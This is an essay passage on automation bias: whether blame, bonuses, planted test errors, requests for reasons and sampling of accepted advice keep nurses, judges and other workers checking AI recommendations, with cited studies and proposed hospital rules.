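Paying people to be accurate has had mixed effects. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in them. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. By contrast, Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that online workers using AI advice to identify fake reviews made better decisions under performance pressure.

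This may be partly because pressure does not give people the knowledge they need to find errors. In Beck's experiment, participants caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors they could detect only by understanding the reporting rules. Paying them more would not have taught them the rules. Similarly, neither punishment nor protection would help a nurse who does not know that leukaemia can cause a sepsis algorithm to make errors.

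Rewarding results can also discourage people from examining AI advice closely. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. Its explanations could reveal that it marked down women and non-White applicants, and participants who saw this were more likely to override it. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. People judged only on results may prefer not to learn why a profitable recommendation is unfair.

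Many laboratory studies probably underestimate how much professionals would check AI advice without the threat of blame. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on automation bias and counted nine that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Experts also know more, so the comparison cannot show that motivation made the difference. But it is consistent with the last column of the table, where concern for the result motivates some of the checking that blame otherwise would.

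A more direct test is under way. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) describes two registered experiments, each with about 400 people, that run until December 2027. Participants forecast product demand with an AI's help, and either they or an analytics team will have to answer for the AI's errors. The second experiment will separate the effects of bearing the blame, being monitored and being able to challenge the AI. If monitoring alone keeps people alert, employers could blame them much less without weakening their checking of the AI's advice.

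### What double protection would leave in place

AB 2575 covered both overriding and relying on a tool, but it still let hospitals discipline poor care, such as following a low rating without looking at the patient. That makes it closer to double protection combined with a duty to examine than to the last row of the table.

How well that duty worked would have depended on whether hospitals enforced it when nothing had gone wrong. An override leaves a record that can prompt questions, but a nurse who accepts a low rating without examining the patient usually leaves no sign of the omission, and most such patients stay well. If hospitals had reviewed only overrides and disasters, the bill's protection for reliance would have made little difference to daily practice, and automation bias would have continued much as it does now.

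The Right to Override Act looks more like the third row, because it protects only overrides. A nurse who rejected every recommendation without reading it would lose that protection, but nurses would still have an incentive to override in close cases, where an honest nurse could go either way.

Blame is only one cause of automation bias. The students in Skitka's simulator had no manager to fear, yet they followed instructions that accurate gauges contradicted. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, suggest that people also conform to an algorithm because their workplace treats it as legitimate. These other causes would remain if employers stopped punishing overrides, and would not grow much if they stopped punishing reliance. Under any of the four rules, hospitals would need other ways to keep people checking AI advice.

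### Test cases with known answers

An employer can plant errors in the AI's advice and see who notices. Airport security already uses software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards. In a hospital, false alerts about real patients could cause harm, so it would be safer to use old records. A nurse might work through 20 cases a year in which the tool's recommendation was wrong, mixed with others in which it was right.

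Planted errors also counter people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images of cluttered baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. As an AI becomes more reliable, its errors become rarer and easier to miss, unless planted cases make errors more common.

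Such a test can show which mistakes people let through. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts marked student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, their final marks were 22% further from the correct one if the researchers had labelled the score as AI-generated instead of human. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. A school that ran this exercise and got the same result would learn that its markers need to be most suspicious of an AI's low marks.

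Hospitals should use the results for training. If they used them for discipline, nurses might check carefully only when they suspected a test. The Tech Policy Press article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* recommends testing people after they have used a system for some time, and considering whether they have enough time to scrutinize its output. A nurse who catches 18 of 20 errors in a quiet room may catch far fewer on a night shift.

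### Reasons for following as well as overriding

Beck's experiment also tested what happens when only overrides take extra work. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other participants did, both wrong and correct, so they let more errors through but were no less accurate overall. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the participants.

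So the extra work made people agree with the AI more often without making their decisions worse overall. The overall result would be worse in a hospital where accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. Typing a number is also easier than justifying a clinical judgement, so a longer form could make nurses agree with the AI even more often.

Asking nurses for reasons both when they follow the AI and when they override it would remove this tilt, but the timing and wording of the request matter too. Lerner and Tetlock's conclusions imply that, before they decide, nurses should know that someone may ask for their reasons. Patil and colleagues point out that people hear a demand to defend themselves very differently from a request to help the reviewer understand.

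### Sampling accepted advice

Hospitals can also review a random sample of recommendations that staff accepted. Of these checks, only this one directly examines mistaken reliance in real work. Nobody seems to have published a trial of it with AI advice.

Sampling alone is a slow way to find errors. If 5% of the recommendations that a nurse accepts are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain one error on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none (0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%). Reviewers would learn more from each case by checking whether the nurse examined the patient, which they can do even when the recommendation was right. They could then use sampling to measure whether nurses check recommendations, and keep test cases for measuring whether nurses can spot errors.

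Engineers could adopt all of this easily, because power companies and airlines already train staff in simulators where an instructor can make a warning false. Courts have fewer options because they can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Judges can therefore practise only on the files of defendants whom some court released. Reviewers who sample cases where the judge followed the algorithm's advice will find some mistakes among the defendants released, but for those jailed they can check only whether the judge gave a reason of their own.
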